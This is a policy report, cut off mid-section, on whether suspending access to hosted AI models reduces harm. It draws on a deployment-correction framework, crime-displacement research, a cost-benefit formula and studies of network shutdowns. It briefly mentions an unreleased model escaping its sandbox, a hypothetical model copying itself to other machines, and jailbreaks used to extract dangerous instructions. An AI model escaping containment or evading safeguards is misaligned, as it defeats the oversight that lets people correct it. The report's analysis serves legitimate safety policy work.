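# When Suspending Access to an AI Service Is an Effective Emergency Response

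## What suspending access to an AI service involves

Suspending access to an AI service means temporarily withdrawing a model, or a whole service built on models, from all of its users or a large class of them. Providers can do this because most people who use a powerful AI model never hold a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on computers the provider controls, and the provider can stop answering. A company may decide to suspend access itself, or a government may order it. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew two models from every customer but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a government order as the reason. Whether a suspension makes anyone safer depends first on the route a request takes and who runs each part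 of that route.

### The path of a request

A request to an AI model starts when a person types a question into a chat app or a company's software sends one through the provider's API, the interface that other firms' programs use to reach the model. The provider's system first checks which account is asking and whether it has used up its allowance. Automated checks on content follow. On Claude Fable 5 these run on every request, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* they cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The model, which runs on chips in a data centre, begins to write only after these checks, and a check can still cut the answer off midway.

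A provider can block an account, reject a request during its checks, remove the model from the servers, or, at the extreme, cut power to the servers.

In that simple case, one company controls the whole service. Many business customers instead buy access through a cloud company, and then it matters who runs the servers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude in two ways. With Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon handles sign-in, access control and billing, while Anthropic manages the servers that run the models. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the servers and sets the rate limits. Developers cannot access the Bedrock accounts that hold their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon also polices Bedrock for abuse. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up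 to 30 days in most cases, does not share it with the developer, and may suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

A developer that wants to remove a model from Bedrock therefore seems to need Amazon's cooperation, and Amazon is the company in a position to see which Bedrock customer is misusing the model. Changes can also reach other companies' clouds late. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology checks on 6 August 2026, the new version went to its own apps and developer platform first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Removing a model is simpler than updating a filter and may well be faster, but it still requires someone at another company to act.

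Apps that other firms build on a model form another layer below the resellers. Someone using a study aid may not know whose model it runs on. If the model's developer closes the app maker's account, all the app's users lose the service. To shut out only one user, the developer may need the app maker's records to identify that person.

### From one account to the whole service

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, provides the standard list of what a provider can do. It uses "deployment correction" to mean a restriction that a developer puts on a model already in use, and it lists twenty in five groups, drawing heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. Four of the groups limit who may use the model, how often they may use it, what it can do, and what they may use it for. The fifth is shutdown. The table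 below arranges the main options from narrow to broad and adds one that companies have since made routine, the automatic switch to a weaker model.

| Measure | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Refuses one user, group or internet address | OpenAI has blocked individual internet addresses |
| Blocking a kind of request | Refuses certain content from everyone | Claude Opus 5 refuses attempts to extract its internal reasoning |
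| Falling back to a weaker model | Passes risky requests to a less capable model | Claude Fable 5 hands flagged biology questions to Opus 5 |
| Slowing the service | Caps the number of prompts or outputs per hour | A scenario in which O'Brien and colleagues have a company restore an hourly cap after misuse |
| Blocking a region | Refuses requests from one country | OpenAI blocked users in Italy |
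| Withdrawing a model | Takes one model away from all users | Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours |
| Closing the service | Stops answering altogether | Another of their scenarios, in which a fault shuts the API to all but a few essential users |

The first three rows are targeted restrictions and the last three are suspensions. Slowing the service falls in between, because a high cap hinders only heavy automated use, while a very low one amounts to a suspension.

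A restriction that covers only some requests can still have broad effects. When Fable 5 declines a request in the Claude app, the user gets an answer from an Opus model instead, with a notice that the model has changed. A business using Fable 5 through the API gets no answer to a declined request unless it has set up a substitute beforehand. Because the biology checks catch a large share of questions with both harmless and harmful uses, Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, which for a working virologist is close to losing the model. As a remedy, Anthropic offers programmes that give verified security and life-science users fuller access, as described in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

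Providers can make even broad measures less blunt through what the 2023 framework calls allowlisting, which means shutting out everyone except customers approved in advance. O'Brien and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, someone uses AI agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country's government, and the company caps prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, users of a leaked model devise jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and use them on a different company's hosted model, which starts giving out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. That company's engineers cannot fix the vulnerabilities fast enough. It considers keeping approved customers connected, but withdraws the model from everybody because the attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue.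 These examples are not evidence that the measures work, though the second shows how attackers could exploit an exemption.

The framework also includes a procedure borrowed from cybersecurity. A company decides in advance what would trigger each measure, watches for the triggers, acts, and afterwards repairs the model and reviews what went wrong. Under the framework, some triggers should work automatically where people would react too slowly. The "act" stage includes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which fixes its cause. Suspending access is a form of containment. It gives the company time, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone can use the time to find a repair, test it and show that the model is fit to return.

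Companies have adopted the terms for suspending access more readily than they have provided details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which lists reduced access, a return to an earlier version and, "as a last resort", full removal from the market. The assessors criticized the policy for not specifying what would trigger any of these measures.

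O'Brien and colleagues deliberately limited the scope of their framework. It applies only where the developer or another upstream company controls access, and they call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. They do not recommend who should have the authority to shut a model down. They also focused on catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the political order. They accept that a company might shut a model down for less, but an argument for shutdown based on such high stakes doesn't automatically apply to a series of minor hacks.

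### Emergencies and suspensions

In this report, suspending access counts as an emergency response when harm is under way or close and waiting for the ordinary process, such as a full investigation or a court case, would itself do damage. Whoever imposes the suspension must also intend it to be temporary.

British law on emergencies has a similar shape. Under *Emergency powers*, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers may make special regulations only when an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" and the need is urgent. The Act treats a delay as serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, although ministers can make new ones, which is a reminder that an end date on paper does not guarantee an end. (Who may order an AI company to act, and for how long, is a separate matter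 of legal powers.)

The marks rule out job losses spreading over a decade, which could do great damage but where no week's delay is decisive. O'Brien and colleagues also doubted whether deployment corrections would help with slow social harms like these. Tay is a harder case, because it was already producing toxic messages when Microsoft withdrew it. Still, a few more days of them would probably have harmed Microsoft more than anyone else, so it is hard to call this an emergency. Most of the early experience was of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists revoking access as a response to an AI emergency and adds that companies had so far done it for "comparatively minor incidents".

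A suspension also differs from three decisions that news reports easily confuse with it. One is not releasing a model, or releasing it only to a few users. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had given models of that class only to a small number of vetted partners. Holding a model back disappoints people who hoped to use it, but they have not yet built products or work routines around it, whereas a suspension takes away something already in use.

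A permanent ban also removes access, but with no plan to restore it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations have responded to real AI incidents, has separate categories for limits imposed because of an incident (such as halting use in one country), withdrawal from commercial markets, and routine rules about who may use a system. A suspension can still become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. For example, one shutdown option in the 2023 framework is a moratorium that lasts until an independent reviewer approves the model's return, which may never happen.

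Pausing research is different from suspending access to a service. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it had stopped certain runs of those models on its research computers. Such a pause can be a sensible response to a danger inside the laboratory, but it does not stop a customer from misusing a model already on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, use by the company's own staff and release to outsiders as separate stages with separate safeguards. Suspension, as the term is used here, applies to release to outsiders.

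### What stays out of reach

Shutting down an AI system is "relatively technically straightforward" if the system is confined to data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The difficulty is that it may not be confined to them.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Nobody can recall a stolen copy either. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers who release or leak weights cannot decommission the systems that other people build from them. O'Brien and colleagues write that developers might also lose control if an attacker reconstructs a model by studying its answers, or if a model copies itself to other machines, a possibility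 they called hypothetical in 2023.

Cloud companies offer a partial way round this. Running a large model for many users takes a great deal of computing power, and in 2023 O'Brien and colleagues judged that most large deployments, including those of open models, ran on cloud companies' machines. A cloud company could therefore find a harmful large-scale operation and switch it off, whoever made the model. This works best against big operations, however, and developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. A cloud company cannot cut off an attacker who runs a capable open model on a good desktop computer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found commercial technology for fifteen of them already in production. But that finding applies only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The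 ratings also rest on evidence from commercial providers and do not adequately cover models on consumer hardware.

Suspending access also cannot recall answers that the model has already delivered. If a user has received a design for a dangerous pathogen and shared it, containment of that incident has failed, as O'Brien and colleagues put it. Closing the account may still stop the next user from getting such a design. How much a suspension can still prevent therefore depends on whether the attacker needs the model once or repeatedly.

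Very few AI suspensions have been large enough to study, so much of the evidence on what happens when an authority cuts off a widely used service comes from network shutdowns. A network shutdown is a deliberate cut or slowdown of internet, phone or social media service in an area, usually on a government's order. Shutdowns are the best-studied comparison because governments have imposed them often enough, and in enough places, for researchers to compare what happened with and without them. As in an AI suspension, everyone loses a general-purpose tool so that a few people cannot misuse it. But a shutdown also stops people from reaching one another, which losing an AI model mostly does not.

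## How to tell harm reduced from harm moved or delayed

A suspension is effective to the extent that less harm happens with it than would have happened without it. What would have happened without it can differ greatly from what happened before it. A fall in attacks after the suspension is weak evidence that it worked if attacks were already declining, while a suspension that only holds attacks level has succeeded if they were about to triple. No one can observe what would have happened if the provider had left the service running, so any verdict on a suspension depends on an estimate.

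The estimate has to cover more than the suspended service, because people who lose one tool often have others.

### Four outcomes that look the same to the provider

Suppose a criminal group uses a hosted model to write phishing emails, and the provider suspends the model. If the group gives up, the suspension has prevented harm. If it switches to a rival company's model, the harm has only moved, and if it waits until the service returns, the harm is only delayed. The group may also switch to an open-weight model with no safeguards, where no company can monitor it, and do more damage than before. In all four cases the group's requests fall to zero during the suspension, so the provider can't tell from its request logs alone which one happened.

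OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case of moved harm that the company discovered almost by accident. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused and the user went quiet, so the refusal appeared to have prevented the harm. At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and memes on several websites, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

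A refusal is much narrower than a suspension, but OpenAI would have known even less after a suspension, because the user could not have returned with the status report. Companies see little of what happens outside their own platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company could not verify what banned hackers did elsewhere. OpenAI also did not connect an influence operation on Anthropic's models to a group it had itself removed until Anthropic published the details.

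Even with good data, it can be hard to tell whether harm has moved or got worse. In August 2010 the drug company Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and misuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, heroin deaths rose, and several economists concluded that the change had driven users to heroin. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) re-examined the question using newly released records of every pain pill sold in the United States. It found that users had moved to generic oxycodone, the same drug from other manufacturers, and that the change had no overall effect on deaths from opioids or heroin. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of their calculations, the earlier result reappeared.

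By one rough estimate, generics replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities where misuse had been high. By 2010, Purdue had become one supplier among many, much like a provider that suspends one of several similar AI models. The dispute over heroin also shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on which substitutes the researchers count.

### What criminologists have found

Criminologists call it displacement when crime continues in another form after someone blocks one way of committing it. Harm from AI misuse may likewise move to another service, tool, place, time or method. Many criminologists long assumed that displacement was more or less inevitable, because they thought offenders were driven to offend whatever the circumstances.

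*Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) argued that an offender switches to an alternative only if it offers roughly the same rewards without much more risk or effort. When a German law made motorcyclists wear helmets, a thief without one became conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise much in response. When suppliers in England and Wales removed the poison from household gas, suicides by gas ended, again without a substantial shift to other methods. These are among the clearest cases of harm prevented, because people could have turned to something else and mostly did not.

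Clarke and Weisburd also described the opposite of displacement, which they named diffusion of benefits: a fall in crime among people, places or times that the measure did not target. One English bus company put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped across the whole fleet. At an English university, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after the university installed a camera. The fall was just as large in the one car park that the camera did not cover, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police.

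Clarke and Weisburd give two reasons why benefits spread. Offenders may overestimate their chance of getting caught (deterrence), or they may decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble (discouragement). An AI suspension seems a poor deterrent because it applies to everyone alike and so does not make a misuser any more likely to face arrest. Discouragement is more plausible, particularly for people who were only experimenting.

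Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit. Researchers had checked for displacement or diffusion more than 570 times, and saw signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. The table gives the counts by kind, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, and a rough equivalent for the phishing group.

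| What changes | Equivalent after an AI suspension | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Using another company's model | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | Turning from phishing to extortion | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Choosing victims who are easier to fool | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Writing the emails by hand | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Waiting for the service to return | 31 | 36% | 16% |

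In 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the change in crime nearby with the change in the target area. Where crime had moved nearby, the increase there was on average smaller than the fall in the target area, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

These percentages do not carry over directly to AI. Almost half the checks looked at neighbouring places, and only 80 looked at changes of method or time, which matter greatly when the blocked tool is software. A burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets, but a phishing group may need only a few minutes to open an account with another provider. The counts may also be too low. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that displacement can go unseen when offenders move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who observed that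 if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, normal variation in crime rates would hide the shift even if none of them had stopped offending.

The reasons behind the findings are more useful here than the rates. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely than opportunists to look for a substitute, and they prefer substitutes similar to what they already know. A suspension should therefore prevent more harm from casual misusers than from a professional fraud ring or a state agency, and more when the suspended model has no close substitute.

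### Measuring what moves

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a single number for both effects, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares the target area A with a buffer area B, where displaced crime would most likely go, and a control area C, which reflects the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period during or after it, the formula is:

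WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient divides the change in the buffer by the change in the target area, with both measured as a share of crimes in the control area. If crimes in the target area fall from 200 to 100, crimes in the buffer rise from 100 to 130, and the control area stays at 1,000, the quotient is 0.03 ÷ −0.1, or −0.3. This means that three tenths of the crime removed from the target area has reappeared in the buffer. At −1 the intervention has achieved nothing overall, and below −1 it has done more harm than good. A positive value means that the benefits have spread to the buffer.

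If crime in the control area had also risen by 30%, from 1,000 to 1,300, the rise in the buffer would only have matched the trend and the quotient would be zero. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, repeat Clarke's warning that people have sometimes blamed displacement for increases that would have happened anyway. They applied the quotient to extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, where crime fell sharply in the target area and the benefits spread to the surrounding area. They also caution that too large a buffer includes crimes unrelated to the measure.

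For an AI suspension, the target would be incidents traced to the suspended model, the buffer would be incidents traced to its likely substitutes, and the control might be similar crimes committed without AI. No provider has all this information, and nobody has it for open-weight models on private computers. Researchers can sometimes fill the gap with data from outside any one provider, as *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) did for websites that sell cyberattacks. The quotient also needs a steady run of incidents, so it can't be used for a single feared attack, which has no earlier count for comparison.

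### A formula for the net effect

Displacement is only one of the things that decide whether a suspension is worth it. The alarm may be false, the measure may miss some of the harm, and it will certainly inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. A simple formula puts these together:

N = T[p·h·f·(1 − m·e) − c] − k

N is the net effect, which is positive when the measure does more good than harm. All harms have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or any other scale on which one is willing to compare a stolen password with a lost day's work. The values in the right-hand column are made up to show how the parts interact.

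| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | How long the measure lasts | 1 week |
| p | Probability that the alarm is right | 1 or 0.6 |
| h | Harm per week through the service if the alarm is right and nobody acts | 100 |
| f | Share of that harm that the measure stops at the service | 1 |
| m | Share of the stopped harm whose authors carry on elsewhere or later | 0.6 |
| e | Effectiveness of their substitute, where 1 means as harmful as before | 0.5 |
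| c | Collateral harm per week, meaning losses to people who pose no threat | 50 |
| k | One-off cost of any backlash that the measure provokes | 0 |

The product m·e is the fraction of the stopped harm that comes back. Here it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same fraction as in the policing example. The quotient estimates m·e with the sign reversed, if the displaced crimes are about as serious as the original ones and the researchers looked in the right place for them.

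If the alarm is certainly right, the suspension stops 100 units of harm at the service, 30 come back, and innocent users lose 50:

N = 1 × [1 × 100 × 1 × (1 − 0.3) − 50] − 0 = +20

The security gain is the 70 units of harm that stay stopped. If the alarm has only a 60% chance of being right, the expected gain falls to 42 while the collateral harm stays at 50, so the net benefit, N, is −8. This is the probability-weighted average of a net gain of 20 if the threat is real and a net loss of 50 if the alarm is false. The suspension breaks even when the probability that the alarm is right, p, is 50/70, or about 0.71.

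Now suppose that the provider could use a targeted restriction instead, such as blocking the risky kind of request. It stops 80% of the harm at the service and costs innocent users only 5 units. At p = 0.6 it gives:

N = 0.6 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 − 5 = +28.6

The targeted restriction remains the better choice when the alarm is certain, at +51 against +20 for the suspension. The suspension stops another 20 units of harm at the service, of which 14 stay stopped, but it imposes 45 more units of loss. With a certain alarm, the suspension would be better only if the harm rate rose above about 320 a week or the targeted restriction stopped less than about 36% of the harm. Something like the second case happens in a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, where attackers could break into the accounts that the company wanted to spare.

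When the possible harm is very large, suspension can be justified even if the harm is unlikely. If h is 10,000, a suspension with these costs breaks even at a probability of about 0.7%, so a provider could reasonably act on an alarm that is almost certainly false. This is a strong argument for acting early against a possible catastrophe, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants a suspension can justify it by assuming a large enough h.

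When m·e exceeds 1, suspending the model causes more harm elsewhere than it stops at the service, so stronger evidence that the attackers are real weakens the case for suspension. Because m cannot exceed 1, this requires a substitute that does more damage than the original. An open-weight model that never refuses might be one, especially if the move also takes the attackers out of investigators' sight. With m = 0.6 and e = 2, the product is 1.2, and every 100 units of harm stopped at the service become 120 elsewhere. N is then −70 if the threat is certain (p = 1) and −62 at p = 0.6.

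Attackers can nearly always find another tool, so the harm a suspension prevents depends partly on how well the substitute works for them (e). If it is slow, unreliable or beyond their skill, the suspension may still prevent most of the harm. If it is just as good, the suspension prevents only the harm that would have come from people who give up. OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers it banned in 2025 had gained abilities they could not have got from public sources. If they had gained none, they could replace much of what they lost by using those sources, though perhaps less conveniently.

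### What a delay is worth

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price tripled and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. According to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, the price returned to about its old level within four months, and the main health measures did so within about 18 months. The trade continued, but there were fewer admissions for a time. When harm occurs steadily, interrupting it is a real gain even if it later resumes in full.

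Delaying a single planned attack, however, saves nobody by itself if the attackers carry it out unchanged a week later. Nor does a delay reduce a stream of harm if criminals save up their work and catch up afterwards. In the formula, people who wait like this belong in m, and their e is 1 if the service comes back unchanged.

The result can therefore depend on what the provider does during the suspension. Suppose that, in the earlier example in which the alarm is certain, the 60% who persist wait for the model to return and then carry out all their plans. The product m·e is now 0.6 and N is −10. If engineers use the week to fix the weakness, and the fix defeats nine attempts in ten, e falls to 0.1 and N rises to +44, with the same attackers and the same suspension.

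The repair may also happen outside the AI company. Software makers can fix a flaw that attackers were about to exploit, and a bank can warn customers whose passwords criminals have obtained. Clarke and Weisburd describe a wave of cheque fraud in Toronto and Quebec between 1978 and 1981, which began when banks relaxed their rules for cashing cheques. It subsided quickly once the banks improved their warning systems for stolen cheques and cards. If the banks had stopped cashing cheques under the relaxed rules for a few weeks while they built those systems, the delay would have helped. If they had then resumed under the same rules without better warning systems, they would have let the fraud resume.

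Delaying a planned attack does little good when nobody is working on a repair, or when the repair will take far longer than the suspension can last. The delay can even help the attackers if they practise with another model while the defenders wait for news.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to find new places and learn new methods. Displacement therefore tends to be lowest at the start of a suspension. The formula treats every week as equally useful, so it overstates the benefit of long suspensions. If m·e is 0.3 in the first week and 0.6 in the second, the first week contributes +20 and the second −10. Two weeks are then worse than one, unless a repair arrives in the second.

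Some effects outlast the measure. Clarke and Weisburd cite a review of 18 police crackdowns by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. Six of the studies checked whether crime stayed lower after the crackdown ended, and in five of them it did. But a crackdown leaves offenders afraid that the police may return, and restoring access to an AI service probably doesn't leave a similar fear.

### When no attack follows

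A provider might receive a warning of an attack, suspend its model for a week and see no attack. The suspension may have stopped the attack. The attackers may also have postponed it or carried it out with another tool without anyone connecting it to the warning, or there may have been no attackers. By the definition at the start of this section, the suspension was effective only in the first case, but seeing no attack that week is compatible with all four.

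A quiet week after a suspension is only weak evidence that the suspension worked. In a hypothetical case, the warning has a 60% chance of being right, and a real group, if not stopped, has a 20% chance of attacking in any given week. An observer thinks it equally likely that the suspension stops all such attacks and that it stops none. If it stops all of them, a quiet week is certain. If it stops none, a quiet week is still 88% likely, because the warning may be false (40%) or the group may be real but not ready (48%). A quiet week should therefore raise the observer's confidence that the suspension works from 50% to about 53%.

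A sudden drop in harm that was already under way is much better evidence. If a hundred incidents a week stop on the day the model goes offline, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the incidents may have moved. Later attacks don't prove that the suspension failed. In the example where the alarm is certain, the suspension is worth it even though 30 of the 100 units of harm continue by other means.

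A false alarm also doesn't show that the decision was a bad one. With the example's values, suspending the model on an alarm that is 90% likely to be correct has an expected net effect of +13, even though one time in ten the provider will have shut out its users for nothing. A fair judgment of the decision depends on what the provider knew at the time, while a judgment of the effect depends on what happened. A company or government that has just imposed a suspension has an incentive to treat the two judgments as one.

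More useful evidence comes from investigating the threat itself. Investigators can test whether the reported weakness was real, look for plans on seized computers, and find out what the suspects did next. Tracking the suspects can correct false claims of displacement as well as false claims of success. In Newport News, Virginia, police closed a street-corner marijuana market, and critics claimed that the trade had moved to another market. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the second market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers had appeared there. The equivalent for AI would be to follow particular groups between providers, which requires companies to share what they know about the accounts they close.

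## What network shutdowns have achieved against violence and unrest

Governments in 77 countries have imposed 1,118 network shutdowns since 2016, according to Miner's *Strategic disruptions* (2025). Most research on them measures whether violence or protest rose or fell after people lost their connection, which doesn't show what would have happened if the connection had stayed up. Some of the studies that come closest to estimating that report more favorable results for shutdowns than the rest of the research does.

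### The case for cutting the network

Governments can point to attacks like the one on Mumbai in 2008, which killed 172 people at several sites. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the gunmen were on their phones throughout, taking orders from their superiors and learning where the security forces were. Rehman Malik, Pakistan's interior minister from 2008 to 2013, defended his government's phone shutdowns on similar grounds, saying that terrorists used mobiles to set off bombs, talk to one another and reach the people directing them. If an attack depends on a live phone link, cutting the link might stop it or at least force the attackers to improvise.

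Indian authorities say that shutdowns prevent violence fuelled by rumours on social media and stop mobs from gathering. A false report of a murder can draw a crowd before police arrive or officials have worked out what happened. On this view, delaying a riot by an evening may be enough to prevent it, because anger over a rumour may fade, whereas attackers with a plan can wait.

The usual example is Sri Lanka, where mobs used Facebook to organise attacks on Muslims in 2018. The Human Rights Research Center reports that a temporary block on social media was partly credited with calming the violence. But riots also end on their own, so this case alone can't show whether the block helped.

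Governments have mostly asserted, without showing, that shutdowns work. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) write in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* that no government has presented evidence that a particular shutdown was necessary. Two human rights groups make a similar complaint about India in *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities*. This lack of evidence does not show that the governments are wrong. Public support for shutdowns in India is growing, according to *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, by Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis.

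### Attacks that came a day later

Pakistan is a good place to test Malik's argument because its government shut down mobile service in particular districts on particular days to prevent attacks. *Can Cellphone Shutdowns Stop Terrorist Violence?* (Mustafa, 2023) combines records of these shutdowns with daily counts of terrorist attacks in each district from January 2012 to December 2017. Comparing each district with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between districts, such as geography. Attacks fell on the day of a shutdown and rose the day after.

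The fall on the day of the shutdown supports Malik. It is more impressive if officials were choosing dangerous days than if they picked days at random. But extra police may well have been on the streets too, and they may have caused some of the fall.

Mustafa attributes the rise on the following day to terrorist groups delaying their attacks until the phones work again. This would be displacement in time, as with the phishing group that waits for an AI model to return. Mustafa concedes that the cause is hard to establish. Another possible cause is that the extra police had gone home.

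Mustafa concludes that the shutdowns produced no overall decline in violence. A shutdown could still save lives if it delayed an attack by a day, from a crowded festival to an ordinary morning, but a count of attacks would not show this benefit.

The pattern does not reappear in worldwide data. *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (Mustafa, 2022), a separate report for GNET, compared daily deaths and injuries from terrorism in 146 countries between 2016 and 2019 with nationwide network cuts and slowdowns recorded by the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners. After controlling for the country, year, month, type of attack and deaths on the previous day, Mustafa found no statistically significant link between disruptions and casualties. Bans on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp were not significantly linked to deaths either.

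Mustafa takes this as a sign that disruptions may not affect terrorism, because any extra policing should have made them look more effective than they were. But the estimate is too imprecise to conclude much from. It is about 1.8 more deaths on a day of disruption, with a standard margin of error from 1.4 fewer to 4.9 more, and 1.4 fewer deaths a day would be a valuable reduction. The estimate for the day after a disruption is 2.2 fewer deaths, which shows no sign of the rebound seen in Pakistan but could also be due to chance.

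The worldwide data also include every national cut or slowdown, whatever its purpose, even those meant to stop cheating in school exams. Counterterrorism was the most common official reason, but Access Now judged that the most likely real motive was usually to control information. Even if cutting the network sometimes prevents a bombing, averaging those days with exam days would hide that effect. The data leave out local shutdowns, which were the kind Pakistan used.

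### Crowds without phones

Research on shutdowns and protest starts with Egypt, where President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet and mobile networks nationwide in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) compares that day with 25 January, when the unrest began. Protests in Cairo had stayed in and around Tahrir Square until the shutdown, but on the 28th they broke out across the city. By 6 p.m. the crowds had overwhelmed the police. The government called in the army, which remained largely neutral, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

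Hassanpour argues that the shutdown itself helped to spread the protests. Slee, reviewing an early version of the argument, suggests it may have done so by angering people who had kept out of politics, forcing people to talk face to face, and replacing one big gathering with eight smaller ones. The model behind the argument assumes that people join a protest when enough of their contacts have joined, so someone with many contacts who are staying at home tends to stay at home too. Cutting most of those ties can free small groups to act, and police who can surround one square may not be able to cover eight neighbourhoods.

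Slee thought this possible but was not convinced. The evidence comes from one shutdown in one city, during an uprising that was growing anyway. The 28th was also a Friday, when people gather for midday prayers at mosques all over Cairo, with or without phone service. MERIP's *Revolution and Counter Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011) claims more cautiously that the five-day internet shutdown did not significantly slow the protests. That claim seems safe, but it is much less certain that the shutdown made the protests grow.

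Rydzak and colleagues studied African countries that disrupted the internet or social media between January 2017 and early May 2019. They chose cases in which people were already on the streets, compared daily counts of demonstrations and riots before, during and after the cuts, and saw no strong effect in either direction. Where protest had been building for some time, it generally either spiked after the cut or continued much as before. In Ethiopia, peaceful demonstrations peaked on 29 November 2017, before the government blocked social media, and again on 19 December, in the middle of the block. Ethnic clashes surged during the first few days of the block. Rydzak and colleagues were looking for factors that later research could test and did not try to establish a statistical link.

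In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, a statistical analysis of shutdowns in India, Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns went with much larger increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest. (A bandh is a general strike.) Rydzak's explanation is that when phones stop working, some of the people who would have marched peacefully turn to violence instead. A peaceful march needs a route, a starting time and some agreement about how to behave, which people now arrange by phone, while a riot needs much less planning.

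According to Rydzak, a shutdown turns something harmless into something harmful, so the new violence counts as backlash rather than displacement. But peaceful protest should have fallen as rioting rose if people were simply replacing marches with riots, and Rydzak found any such fall "highly inconsistent". Peaceful action increased when the state used violence during a shutdown.

In December 2018, after riots over rising prices, Sudan's government blocked social media for 68 days. The rioting soon died down, and peaceful, coordinated demonstrations replaced it. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions, organised some of those in the capital. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. The unions were already organised without relying on Facebook, and people could still call one another because the block covered only social media. A total blackout might well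 have a different effect on a loosely organised movement.

The idea that people turn to violence when they can't coordinate applies poorly to AI suspensions, because people can still talk to each other without the model. A suspension could more plausibly cause the anger that Hassanpour describes, although it is hard to imagine people taking to the streets over a chatbot.

*A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) reports that, across countries, protests tend to be fewer where governments shut down the internet or monitor social media. But fewer protests do not in themselves make people safer. A shutdown that stops a hundred peaceful marches and leaves the number of riots unchanged has prevented no harm and has silenced many people who posed no threat.

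### When the state commits the violence

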